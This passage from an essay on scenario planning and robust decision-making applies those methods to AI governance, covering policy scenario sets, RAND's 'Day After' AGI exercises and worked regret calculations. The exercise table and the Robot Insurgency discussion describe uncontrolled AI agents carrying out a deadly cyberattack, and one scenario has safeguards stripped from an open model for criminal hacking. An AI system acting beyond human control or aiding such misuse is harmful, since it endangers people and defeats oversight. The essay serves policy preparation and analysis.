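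4. *Build a few contrasting futures.* Taking the two extremes of each uncertainty gives a two-by-two grid with four futures. The planners write a short history of each one. Many use "backcasting", which means taking the future as given and working out what could have led to it. If they can't find a believable path, they drop or change the scenario.
5. *Test every plan in every future.* The table shows invented results.
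6. *Choose signs to watch for.* If a regulator approved software that reports on chest scans without a doctor, for example, the ministry would have a reason to look at the plan again.

| Future | Radiologists needed | Train 1,000 | Train 400 | Train 700, plus 300 flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs help, doctor must sign | 1,000 | enough | 600 short | enough |
| AI needs help, no signature required | 900 | 100 too many | 500 short | enough |
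| AI reads alone, doctor must sign | 800 | 200 too many | 400 short | enough |
| AI reads alone, no signature required | 400 | 600 too many | enough | 300 too many |

Even without probabilities, the ministry can see that training only 400 works in one future and fails badly in the other three, while the flexible plan is never short. But if the broader course costs more, the ministry can't tell from the table whether the flexibility is worth the price.

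The test also depends on the choice of uncertainties. Cheap AI might lead doctors to order so many more scans that hospitals need 2,000 radiologists. All three plans would fail in that future, but it isn't on the grid, and adding detail to the four scenarios wouldn't reveal it.

### A set of futures or a single story

AI 2027, often called a scenario, is one story with two endings, and its pace was close to its lead author's own forecast. The ministry's grid, by contrast, contains exploratory scenarios, which are meant to cover a range of possibilities whether or not the planners think any of them is likely.

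Writing a single story means saying what happens each month, which can expose gaps in the writers' thinking. It also lets others check the dates, as happened with AI 2027. But a planner who prepares only for that story is relying on a forecast, with all the weaknesses that forecasts have.

Even the most likely story can be very unlikely. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

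$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

If each of the ten steps can happen or fail regardless of the earlier ones, there are 1,024 possible paths. The story in which every step happens is the most probable path, but there is an 89% chance that something else will occur. Such stories are still worth considering because a plan may depend on only two or three of the steps, and it helps to identify which ones.

### Why detail makes a story more believable

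Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \le P(B)$$

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one part of it, and called this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they tested it on professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, although a break in relations is at least as likely as a break combined with an invasion.

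The extra detail supplies a cause. People struggle to see why the two countries would suddenly break off relations, but can easily imagine it after an invasion. They seem to notice that $P(B \mid A)$, the chance of a break after an invasion, is high and forget to multiply it by $P(A)$, the chance of an invasion. In a similar example from Scoblic and Tetlock, people think a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

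Scenario planners add causes and details on purpose, because a vague scenario won't get a manager to change her plans. But the same details may lead her to overestimate how likely the scenario is.

Writing several scenarios doesn't stop people from overestimating how likely they are. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had experts judge the likelihood of possible futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Exactly one of these futures had to happen, so their probabilities should have added up to one. After the experts had split the broad futures into more specific ones and imagined how each might come about, the probabilities they gave added up to well over one. Imagining a path to each future made it seem more likely, and the experts didn't lower the probabilities of the others to compensate.

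Suppose a planner gives each of four such futures a 40% chance. She would then pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first future happens, and the same for each of the other three. Only one ticket would pay out, so she would spend $1.60 to get back $1. A ministry that decided separately how much to spend on each scenario could overspend in the same way.

The exercise distorted the foxes' judgments more than the hedgehogs'. The foxes' openness to many possibilities had helped them in Tetlock's main study, but in this exercise it led them to give too much probability to too many futures. The hedgehogs were more inclined to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit their big idea.

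A planner can correct part of this error by dividing each probability by the total. In the example, each future would then have a 25% chance. Her probabilities would add up to 100%, but they could still be inaccurate, since she may have overestimated some futures much more than others.

### What the experiments found

In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested whether scenario planning improves decisions. They gave management students a business case and had some use scenario planning while others used more traditional planning tools. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. It also improved the quality of decisions on the researchers' measure.

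The comparison was controlled, so the method probably caused the difference. But the participants were students working on a case, with no real outcome to show whether their choices were good. Being less sensitive to wording is an advantage, though a person can be consistent and still pick a bad strategy.

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked experienced professionals to judge long-term investments before and after considering how the investments would fare in particular scenarios. The researchers found no general loss of confidence afterwards, but the professionals came to favour an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had considered and less if it did badly. Those who used several scenarios came to prefer more flexible options.

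A preference for flexibility seems sensible when nobody can predict the future, though flexibility usually requires giving something up. The other result is a reason for caution, because if experts' opinions follow the scenarios they read, whoever chooses the scenarios has a lot of influence over the decision. If a planner gave the health ministry only the two futures in which AI reads scans alone, the ministry would probably vote for fewer radiologists.

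fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reviewed more than 100 books and articles for the think tank's audience of diplomats and officials. It found robust evidence for trained human forecasters and for statistical prediction, but little for "foresight", its term for methods that look for early signals and build scenarios from them. Its author, Thomas Scherer, treats this as a reason for caution, not a verdict against the method, because people in the field have shown little interest in evaluating it.

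A direct test of scenario planning would be hard. Researchers would have to find many organisations facing similar decisions, assign scenario planning to some at random and wait years for the results. Most of the benefit might come in the few cases where something drastic happened. Forecasting shares part of this problem. Researchers can score forecasts quickly, but Scherer points out that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to better policy, since policymakers often ignore them.

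### The case for scenarios in AI governance

In an essay for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks from AI, Corin Katzke argues for more scenario planning. He points to weaknesses in AI forecasting, including disagreement among experts and the lack of a clear reference class. On Metaculus, forecasts for yes-or-no questions about AI had an average Brier score of 0.207, not much better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters exchanged millions of words over several months but still disagreed about the risk from AI. Katzke concludes that people who work on AI policy should test their strategies against several plausible futures instead of relying on a single prediction.

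Some newer benchmark forecasts have done better, but predicting scores a year ahead doesn't help much with Katzke's main concern, whether humanity avoids a permanent catastrophe.

The larger gap in the argument is that scenarios aren't good just because forecasts are poor. Scenario writers often rely on the same experts. Katzke describes a study by Kilian and colleagues, who listed 14 features of the future, such as how fast AI improves and which region leads its development. The possible values of these features combine into about 15 million scenarios, which the researchers reduced to four using a survey of experts and a computer program. As Katzke says, those four scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can.

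He also accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners must then judge which scenarios are more likely. He therefore presents scenarios as a complement to forecasting, because they can help people find the right questions to forecast. This claim is more modest and more convincing than the claim that scenarios can replace forecasts.

His best point in favour of scenarios is that uncertainties can interact. A forecaster might ask separately when general AI will arrive and how hard it will be to make safe. Most people worried about safety would prefer it to arrive in 20 years rather than five. But if safety turns out to be easy, an earlier date might be better, because people would get the benefits sooner. Planners have to consider the two uncertainties together to see this, and that becomes difficult as the number of uncertainties grows. Hua and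 Belfield, who studied whether EU competition law would still work under different kinds of AI development, had five variables with 486 combinations. They examined the variables mostly one at a time, so they could have missed such interactions.

Anthropic has used scenarios to decide what research to do. Katzke reports that the company considers three futures, in which making AI safe is easy, moderately hard or close to impossible. It works both on making AI systems safer and on measuring how safe they are. If the problem is easy, the measurements will show that the systems are safe. If it can't be solved, they could help convince other people of the danger. Measurement is useful in all three futures, so Anthropic can start on it without knowing which future it is in. But the scenarios don't show how the company should divide its budget between the two kinds of research.

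### Five futures and two axes

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains one of the most detailed sets of scenarios. It arranges them by two uncertainties. The first is whether AI takes over AI research and improves rapidly, or progress levels off and AI remains a collection of narrower tools. The second is whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. Each of the five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) has two endings. In one ending of Plateau, cheap, useful AI spreads widely after investors lose interest. In the other, a research group strips the safeguards from a freely available model, and criminals use the altered versions for a wave of hacking.

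The two axes make the set of scenarios look simpler than it is. The Centre for Future Generations says in its account of its methods that it started with 25 features of the future and kept nine yes-or-no ones, including automated AI research, a clear front-runner and a binding international agreement. These give $2^9 = 512$ combinations. The centre discarded those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories, which it revised with the help of around 20 outside experts.

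A single judgment can remove many futures at this stage. The centre considered an AI arms race between the United States and China unrealistic unless AI had automated AI research, and that rule eliminates 128 of the 512 combinations. If governments start to race before research is automated, perhaps because they expect it soon, the scenarios won't have prepared readers for it. The centre also left out futures with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse more relevant to policy, not because it considered those futures unlikely. Readers therefore can't estimate how likely misuse is from how often it appears in the stories.

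The centre decided not to give the scenarios probabilities, so that readers would take each one seriously. But it still judged likelihood when it discarded futures as implausible and when it reached one of its main conclusions, that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". If it could make those judgments, it could also have given at least rough odds for the five scenarios.

The first signs favour the faster scenarios. The centre estimated scores on RE-Bench, the test of AI research tasks, for each scenario. For the end of 2025, it estimated about 1 at most in Plateau and 1.21 in Take-off. Epoch AI reported a result of 1.13. The comparison is rough, because the centre started from a 2024 score of 0.75 and the survey that Epoch AI analysed started from 0.60. Progress in the Plateau story has also stalled by late 2026, whereas Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks was still rising at its usual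 rate that September. A plateau could still come later than in the story. Benchmark scores also don't measure the other axis, whether one actor will dominate.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has also described four possible paths for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Because the paths differ mainly in speed, they are closer to a forecast's range of uncertainty than to a set of contrasting worlds. They are a useful reminder that a government's plan should not assume one speed, but the government still has to work out what each speed would mean for its plan.

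Both sets are meant to help policymakers in general. Unlike the usual procedure, neither starts from a particular decision, so it is hard to say whether they have worked. A reader at a finance ministry would still have to choose which plans to compare and test them herself. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, has a closer link to government. It grew out of a full-day exercise that CIGI held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The report recommends that governments immediately assess the most challenging scenarios, but it calls its own findings preliminary.

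### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND has gone back to something like Kahn's artificial experience. In its "Day After" exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the president's senior security advisers during a crisis that involves advanced AI. They discuss what to recommend, learn how the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. Rich Girven of RAND reported in autumn 2025 that his team had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of exercises.

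The table shows four of these scenarios. RAND's European branch developed the last one with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

| Exercise | Runs | Crisis | What participants wanted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China announces a $200 billion project to build general AI within a year, and a US company claims to have built it already | Ways to verify such claims and to work with AI companies |
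| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Fast identification of the attacker |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and others race to build similar weapons | Better detection of new diseases |
| European cyber exercise | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for attacks, then an equally capable model with few safeguards becomes freely available | Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis |

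*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains why identifying the attacker mattered so much. If China was responsible, participants wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled, participants wanted China's help to lock down computer networks, and they could hardly do both. Some steps, which participants called "no-regret" responses, made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over. Participants also found that the government lacked a plan for shutting down infected robots and vehicles.

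*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, describes a similar gap. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France spent part of the exercise debating whether they were facing a crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also had to rely on the AI developer's assessment of its own model.

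Officials could start to fix these concrete problems before a crisis, but the exercises are better at finding problems than at ranking them. In Robot Insurgency, the designers hid the attacker's identity in the first half, so it isn't surprising that participants wanted to know it. In Viral Uplift, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that the 119 participants gave the highest priority to detecting new diseases, as one would expect after a simulated pandemic. As in the experiment with investment experts, the priorities followed the scenario. A government with money for only one of these improvements would need to know which crisis was more likely.

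The need for quick, independent expertise on AI is better supported, since it came up in exercises on three crises. These results aren't fully independent, because the exercises share a format and some of their designers. Also, not all the participants would make the decisions in a real crisis. Only 17 of the 50 in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts.

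RAND's stated aim is to prepare people for a crisis, and its reports list things governments might develop. The reports give no evidence that a government has changed a decision because of an exercise, or that people who have played one respond better afterwards. RAND could test whether playing helps by giving a new crisis to two groups, only one of which had played before.

### How much to spend on each future

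The main objection to scenario planning is that planners without probabilities can't tell how much to spend on each scenario. Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ in one scenario, but is useless in the others. On average, it pays for itself if the probability $p$ of that scenario satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

It would be worth spending $1 billion to protect the power grid from an attack that would do $20 billion of damage if the chance of the attack is above 5%. Calling the attack plausible doesn't show whether the chance is that high, since people use the word for chances of both 1% and 30%.

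Scoblic and Tetlock illustrate the problem with four scenarios that RAND wrote in 2020 about China in 2050. China is triumphant in one, ascendant in another, stagnant in the third and imploding in the last. The scenarios cover so much of the range from rise to fall that they give an American official little idea of what to do. The official could prepare for all four, but Scoblic and Tetlock argue that a country that prepared for every imaginable threat could do little else.

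Defenders of scenarios have a partial reply. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle. This works well for cheap preparations, such as writing or rehearsing a plan, but less well for expensive ones, because money spent on ships for one war can't be spent on another. The formula also shows that planners don't need an exact probability. In the power-grid example, they can disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 40% and still agree to buy the protection.

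Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with forecasts. Good forecasters can't say whether China will be triumphant in 2050, because the question is too vague and too distant. Their forecasts are more useful for precise questions about the near future, but the answers rarely settle a long-term decision. So Scoblic and Tetlock suggest writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, whose answers would indicate whether the world is moving towards it. Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant.

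For a triumphant China, they suggested three questions:

- Will China control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020?
- Will its economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will its international television network have more viewers in Africa each week than Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster?

If forecasters raised their probabilities for several such questions at once, the government could start to adjust before any of the events happened, whereas traditional warning signs, such as large troop movements, have to occur first. Precise questions also make it harder for analysts to interpret events as confirming what they already expect. People often misjudge which events matter while they are happening, and a study of nearly two million US diplomatic cables from the 1970s found that diplomats often did too.

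The arithmetic is simple. If $S$ is the scenario and $Q$ is the event in a short-term question, then

$$P(S) = P(S \mid Q)\,P(Q) + P(S \mid \text{not } Q)\,\big(1 - P(Q)\big)$$

Suppose a scenario has a 60% chance if an event happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If forecasters raise their estimate of the event's chance from 10% to 20%, the scenario's chance rises from 24% to 28%. That change is small, but several forecasts that shifted the scenario's chance in the same direction could add up to a large one, provided they didn't all change for the same reason.

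A question is only useful if the chance of a "yes" differs enough between scenarios. The answer to the growth question was no, because China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023. But growth above 10% would have been surprising even in the triumphant scenario. If it had a 5% chance in that scenario and almost none in the others, a "no" would lower the scenario's probability only from 25% to 24%. A threshold of 6% might have been more informative. If growth above 6% had a 60% chance in the triumphant scenario and 20% in the others, a "no" would lower the probability from 25% to 14%, and a "yes" would raise it to 50%.

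Several groups have developed the idea further. In *Future Indices* (2020), Page, Aiken and Murdick used a crowd of forecasters to connect trends in technology and US-China relations with policy scenarios. RAND and Metaculus have since published a fuller procedure, which Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman summarise in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. They break each scenario down into its driving forces and the visible signals of each, then turn the signals into questions for forecasters. They keep the questions whose answers would be most informative to decision-makers, and use the forecasts to update the scenarios. When an answer contradicts an important assumption, they re-examine the scenario. They describe the approach as exploratory.

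The forecasters' short-term predictions are easy to check because the answers soon arrive. The weak point is the link from those answers to the scenario. In the example, someone had to judge that the scenario had a 60% chance if the event happened and a 20% chance if it didn't. Those judgments are themselves long-range forecasts, and for scenarios set in 2050, nobody will be able to score them for decades. A structural change could also make a sign that used to point to one future point to another. With scenarios only three or four years ahead, researchers could find out much sooner whether such signs pointed the right way.

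## How does robust decision-making choose a plan without agreed probabilities?

Officials can agree to protect a power grid without agreeing on the exact chance of an attack. Robust decision-making applies the same idea to harder choices. Analysts test several plans, often against thousands of simulated futures, to find what would make each plan fail before they discuss how likely those conditions are.

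### Starting from the plan

Planners usually estimate what will probably happen, or give each possible future a probability, and then choose the plan that does best on average. Under deep uncertainty, they often can't agree on the forecast, so they have no agreed way to choose a plan.

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND reversed this order around 2000. They use models and data to test plans, rather than to describe a best-estimate future (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*).

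In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a climate study from 2000 by David Robalino and Lempert. The study went roughly as follows.

1. *Frame the decision.* Analysts list the plans, the uncertainties that nobody controls, the outcomes people care about, and a model that connects them. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. In their model, many simulated buyers made different choices about energy, and those choices affected the economy and each other's later decisions.
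2. *Simulate every plan in many futures.* Some inputs are well known, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation. For others, such as the effect of energy costs on growth, the analysts used a range. There were too many combinations to run them all, so a search program picked 1,611 to stand for the rest.
3. *Find the conditions in which each plan fails.* The analysts narrowed the uncertainties down to the five that mattered most to the choice. In each future, they measured a plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
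4. *Compare the trade-offs.* The combined policy could beat the tax alone if buyers had varied preferences and one of two other things was true. Either the new technologies became much cheaper as production grew, or people learned about them by using them. A government could then look for evidence on those points.
5. *Revise the plan.* The analysts search the combinations they left out for futures in which the favoured plan fails. If they find some, they improve the plan or add a new one, and run the test again.

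The computer helps most in the third step, because nobody can read through a thousand futures and see what the bad ones have in common. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. A search program might find that 150 of the failures are among the 180 futures in which AI improves quickly and the government needs more than a year to hire staff. Those two conditions cover 75% of the failures, and the plan fails in 83% of the futures that meet them. The government now has a short description of what could go wrong, and may decide to speed up hiring.

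Hand-written scenarios can serve the same purpose, but whoever writes them has to guess in advance which combinations of conditions will be dangerous. Robust decision-making identifies those combinations through testing, though only among conditions that someone included in the model.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a government is deciding how to prepare for disruption from AI. It can wait, prepare fully now, or build some capacity now and act later if needed (the staged plan). The table shows the total cost of each plan, including any damage, in three futures, with the regret in brackets.

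| Plan | Slow AI | Steady AI | Fast AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Prepare fully now | 30 (30) | 30 (10) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Staged plan | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 55 (15) | 15 |

In the fast future, for example, the cheapest plan costs 40 and waiting costs 100, so waiting has a regret of 60. The staged plan is the cheapest in only one future, but its regret is never more than 15.

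This doesn't prove that the government should choose the staged plan. If AI were certain to develop slowly, the plan would waste 10. The case for it depends on the other two futures being likely enough to matter, so the government still needs to think about probabilities.

It may not need to know them precisely, though. Suppose everyone accepts a 15% chance of the steady future but people disagree about the chance of the fast one, $f$. The slow future then has a chance of $0.85 - f$, and the average costs are

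$$\text{wait} = 0.15 \times 40 + 100f = 6 + 100f$$

$$\text{staged} = 10(0.85 - f) + 0.15 \times 20 + 55f = 11.5 + 45f$$

Waiting is cheaper only if $f$ is below 10%. Full preparation has an expected cost of $30 + 10f$, which is the lowest of the three only if $f$ is above about 53%. An official who thinks the fast future has a 12% chance and one who thinks it has a 50% chance should therefore choose the same plan. Forecasters of AI have not settled on a probability, but the officials need to agree only that it is between 10% and about 53%.

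The 10% threshold depends on the chance of the steady future and, even more, on the costs. If the steady future has a 5% chance, the threshold rises to about 15%, and if it has a 25% chance, the threshold falls below 5%. If waiting in the fast future costs 60 instead of 100, waiting is the cheapest plan until the chance of that future reaches 37%. Two people who both give the fast future a 25% chance could therefore choose different plans because they disagree about how much waiting would cost in it. Analysts can find such disagreements by varying the costs as they vary the probabilities.

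### Robust in what sense?

People use several rules to pick a robust plan, and the rules can disagree about this small table.

A government that judges each plan only by its worst case would prepare fully now, because that plan never costs more than 40. It would make the same choice even if full preparation cost 39 in the slow future, where waiting costs nothing.

If it wants to keep its *largest regret* as small as possible, it would choose the staged plan, whose largest regret is 15, compared with 30 or 60 for the other plans. Regret includes the money that caution can waste.

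The rule most closely associated with Lempert's group is to look for a plan that is *good enough in most futures*. Philosophers and analysts call this robust satisficing. Its result depends on what counts as good enough:

| Highest acceptable cost | Wait | Prepare fully now | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 3 futures | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 20 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 40 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

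Each plan ranks first at one of these limits. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the literature on how small a regret must be to count as small, and they presume decision-makers set the limit themselves. An official who already favours a plan could therefore choose a limit at which it ranks first.

Setting the limit before anyone sees the results would prevent this, but people often don't know what limit is reasonable until they see what is possible. No plan has a cost of 5 in all three futures, for example. A sensible compromise is to publish the results for several limits, so others can see whether the choice of plan depends on which limit is used.

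McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, offer another definition of robustness: giving up a little expected performance to do much better in the worst cases. If the fast future has an 8% chance and the steady one 15%, waiting costs 14 on average and the staged plan 15.1. The staged plan adds 1.1 to the government's average cost but cuts its worst possible cost from 100 to 55. Many people would accept that trade, much as they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

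### The lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins compared such rules on a standard test problem in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (2007). A town next to a clear lake wants economic development, which will pollute the water with phosphorus. If the phosphorus passes an unknown threshold, the water will suddenly turn cloudy and may never recover. The problem resembles some decisions about AI because the town learns most about the danger by getting close to it.

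A university course, ENGS 199.20, later rebuilt the model in *Lab 4* (2025) and published the code and results. The lab's author couldn't fully reproduce the original and had to read one plan's settings off a chart, so the figures below, which come from the lab, may differ from those of Lempert and Collins.

In the lab's version, the phosphorus level $X$ changes each year according to

$$X_{t+1} = 0.2\,X_t + b_t + L_t \quad (+\,0.25 \text{ if } X_t \text{ is at or above the threshold})$$

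The lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus from one year to the next. Natural sources add $b_t$, which averages 0.1, and the town adds $L_t$. Once the lake passes the threshold, it also recycles 0.25 a year, which helps keep it cloudy. The town gains one unit of value for each unit of pollution it allows and loses 10 units of value every year the lake is cloudy.

Evidence from nearby lakes puts the threshold at around 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. If the town fully trusts this estimate, its best choice is plan A, which allows pollution of 0.31 at once and lets it rise by 0.027 a year. Plan G is much more cautious. It starts at 0.01, lets pollution rise by at most 0.01 a year and keeps a safety margin about twice as large as plan A's. Under both plans, the town revises its estimate of the threshold as it learns more and adjusts its pollution.

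The lab simulated 100 years, 100 times for each threshold, and discounted later years at 3%.

| True threshold | Value of plan A | Value of plan G | Regret of the worse plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.24 | 7.27 | 7.98 (plan G) |
| 0.3 | −310.81 | −17.38 | 293.43 (plan A) |

The huge loss follows from the equation. The lake starts at 0.125, so in an average year plan A takes it to $0.2 \times 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435$, which is above a threshold of 0.3. Plan A lets the town cut its pollution once it learns of its mistake, but by then it is too late. Even with no pollution, a cloudy lake settles at $(0.1 + 0.25)/0.8$, or about 0.44, so it stays cloudy almost permanently. A loss of 10 a year from the second year onwards, discounted at 3%, comes to about 315.

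How confident would the town have to be to choose plan A? If $z$ is the chance that the threshold is 0.9 and $1 - z$ the chance that it is 0.3, plan A has the lower expected regret only when

$$293.43\,(1 - z) < 7.98\,z$$

This requires odds of about 37 to 1, or 97% confidence. Plan A looks safe on the town's estimate, which puts a threshold of 0.3 more than three standard deviations below the mean, but the town must be at least 97% sure that its lake resembles the lakes the estimate came from. People who have seen forecasts fail after a structural change might hesitate to claim that.

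The lab also applied the "good enough" rule, using a maximum acceptable regret of 12, taken from Lempert and Collins. Plan G stayed within this limit at all seven thresholds tested, from 0.3 to 0.9. Plan A exceeded it whenever the threshold was below 0.6. The lab compared only these two plans, so a third plan between them might have done better than either.

Lempert and Collins tried three kinds of robustness: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, doing well enough in many futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar plans, so although these rules can disagree, they need not when one mistake is far worse than the other. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust plan may be preferable to the optimal one if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different plans to choose from. The second condition matters because none of the plans is robust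 if each fails badly in some future.

In a later study of the lake, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) object that combining economic gains and water quality in a single score hides the conflict between them. They kept the objectives separate and searched for plans that could not be improved on one without getting worse on another. When they changed the assumptions about the lake, the plan with the highest expected utility became much worse on every objective, while some of the other plans still did well. However, the lake was imaginary, and the researchers knew its equations because they had written them.

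### Do probabilities come in unannounced?

Many economists and philosophers think the town should use probabilities. On their view, a rational person gives each future a probability and each outcome a value, or utility, and chooses the plan with the highest average utility. The philosopher John Broome, who wrote about climate policy, accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, but still advises policymakers to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

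Lempert's group accepts expected utility when the risks are well understood. They worry that the best plan under one guess may be terrible under others that the evidence doesn't rule out, as plan A is.

One response is to use a range of probabilities. In the AI example, suppose the evidence allows anything from a 5% to a 60% chance of the fast future, while the chance of the steady future stays at 15%. The government could then judge each plan by its highest average cost across that range, which is 66 for waiting, 36 for full preparation and 38.5 for the staged plan. It would choose full preparation because of the 60% estimate, even though the staged plan has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of the fast future is between 10% and 53%.

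Mogensen and Thorstad think that giving extreme members this much power is a mistake, and that the appeal of robustness comes from listening to the committee as a whole. But to say that *most* of the committee favours the staged plan, someone has to measure how much of the committee lies between 10% and 53%. That measure looks like a probability distribution over probabilities. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, had pointed out that such a distribution can be averaged into a single probability. If an official spreads her confidence evenly from 5% to 60%, her average is 32.5%.

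Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, though they are unsure how persuasive it is. A probability distribution covers a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. If the evidence is too weak to support any exact number, then no member of the committee has the correct one, so measuring the committee isn't the same as giving probabilities to its members. Mogensen and Thorstad also note that Lempert and others often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct number exists but nobody has found it.

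The reply fails completely for the simpler and more common version of the rule, in which analysts count futures instead of weighting them by probability. Exactly one future will happen, so counting them gives each the same weight, as a uniform probability distribution would. Counting also makes the result depend on how the analyst divides up the futures. In the AI example, the staged plan costs no more than 20 in two of the three futures. If an analyst splits the fast future into three versions (for example, led by one company, several companies or a government) and the costs stay the same, the plan is good enough in only two of five futures, which is no longer most of them, even though nothing about the world has changed.

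The same problem affects a simulation with 1,611 futures. If analysts sample many futures with fast AI and few with slow AI, plans for fast AI will tend to look robust. Someone who refuses to state probabilities may then be relying on probabilities implied by the sample, which nobody has examined.

### Is "good enough" better than "best"?

Even if it is legitimate to count futures or probabilities, it isn't obvious why a plan should be *good enough* in most of them rather than the *best* in most of them. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed considering every possible way to assign probabilities to the futures, weighting these assignments equally, and choosing the plan that is best under the largest share. In the AI example, the staged plan is best under 68% of the assignments, full preparation under 26% and waiting under 6%.

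Starr's rule can penalize a plan for having similar alternatives. Suppose the government replaces the staged plan with three slightly different versions, which share its 68% equally. Each gets about 23%, so full preparation wins with 26%, although the staged plans are as good as before. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to similar candidates splitting the vote in an election. Looking for plans that are good enough works like approval voting, where people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so similar plans don't split the vote.

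This defence works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed, such as a cost below 40. Lempert's group usually measures regret, which depends on the other plans being compared. Suppose someone adds a crash programme that costs 60 in the slow and steady futures but only 5 in the fast one. Its largest regret is 60, so nobody would choose it. But it lowers the best possible cost in the fast future to 5, which raises the largest regret of the staged plan to 50 and that of full preparation to 35. The government would then switch to full preparation, even though the only change was the addition of a plan it rejected.

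Lempert and his co-authors defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish compared with their alternatives. This is a realistic account of what officials want, but Mogensen and Thorstad give another reason to prefer a fixed standard for the largest risks. If every available plan ends in catastrophe, none has much regret. A government that looked only at regret might therefore settle for the least bad plan when it should be searching for new ones.

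A plan can meet a fixed standard and still be worse than another plan in every future. Planners can avoid this by first rejecting any plan that another beats in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad think a more serious problem is that nobody has shown approval voting to be the best voting method for this purpose. There are many methods besides these two, including some that don't need a standard for "good enough".

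### Would broad probabilities give the same advice?

A defender of expected utility can also reply that the lake example doesn't count against the theory. Plan A was best only for a town nearly certain of its threshold. A less certain town that gave a threshold of 0.3 a 5% chance and one of 0.9 a 95% chance would choose plan G by ordinary averaging. In the AI example, anyone who gives the fast future a chance between 10% and 53% would choose the staged plan without any special rule. On this view, overconfident people should spread their probabilities more widely and can keep the theory.

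This reply is strong in both examples, but a wider spread of probabilities does not always lead to more caution. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* describes earlier studies of the lake in which a rational planner first cut pollution as uncertainty about the threshold grew, then returned to polluting heavily as it grew further. She did so because when the threshold could be almost anywhere, cutting pollution barely changed the chance of crossing it.

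Suppose each ton of pollution earns the town \$1 million and a cloudy lake would cost \$50 million. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 10 tons, each ton the town gives up within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That is worth \$5 million, more than the ton would earn. If the range is 100 tons wide, giving up a ton lowers the chance by only one point, worth \$0.5 million, so the town should pollute if it wants the best result on average. A planner who wanted to limit her worst case would still hold back. The two approaches then lead to different choices, and the town has to decide whether to accept a larger risk of disaster for a better average result.

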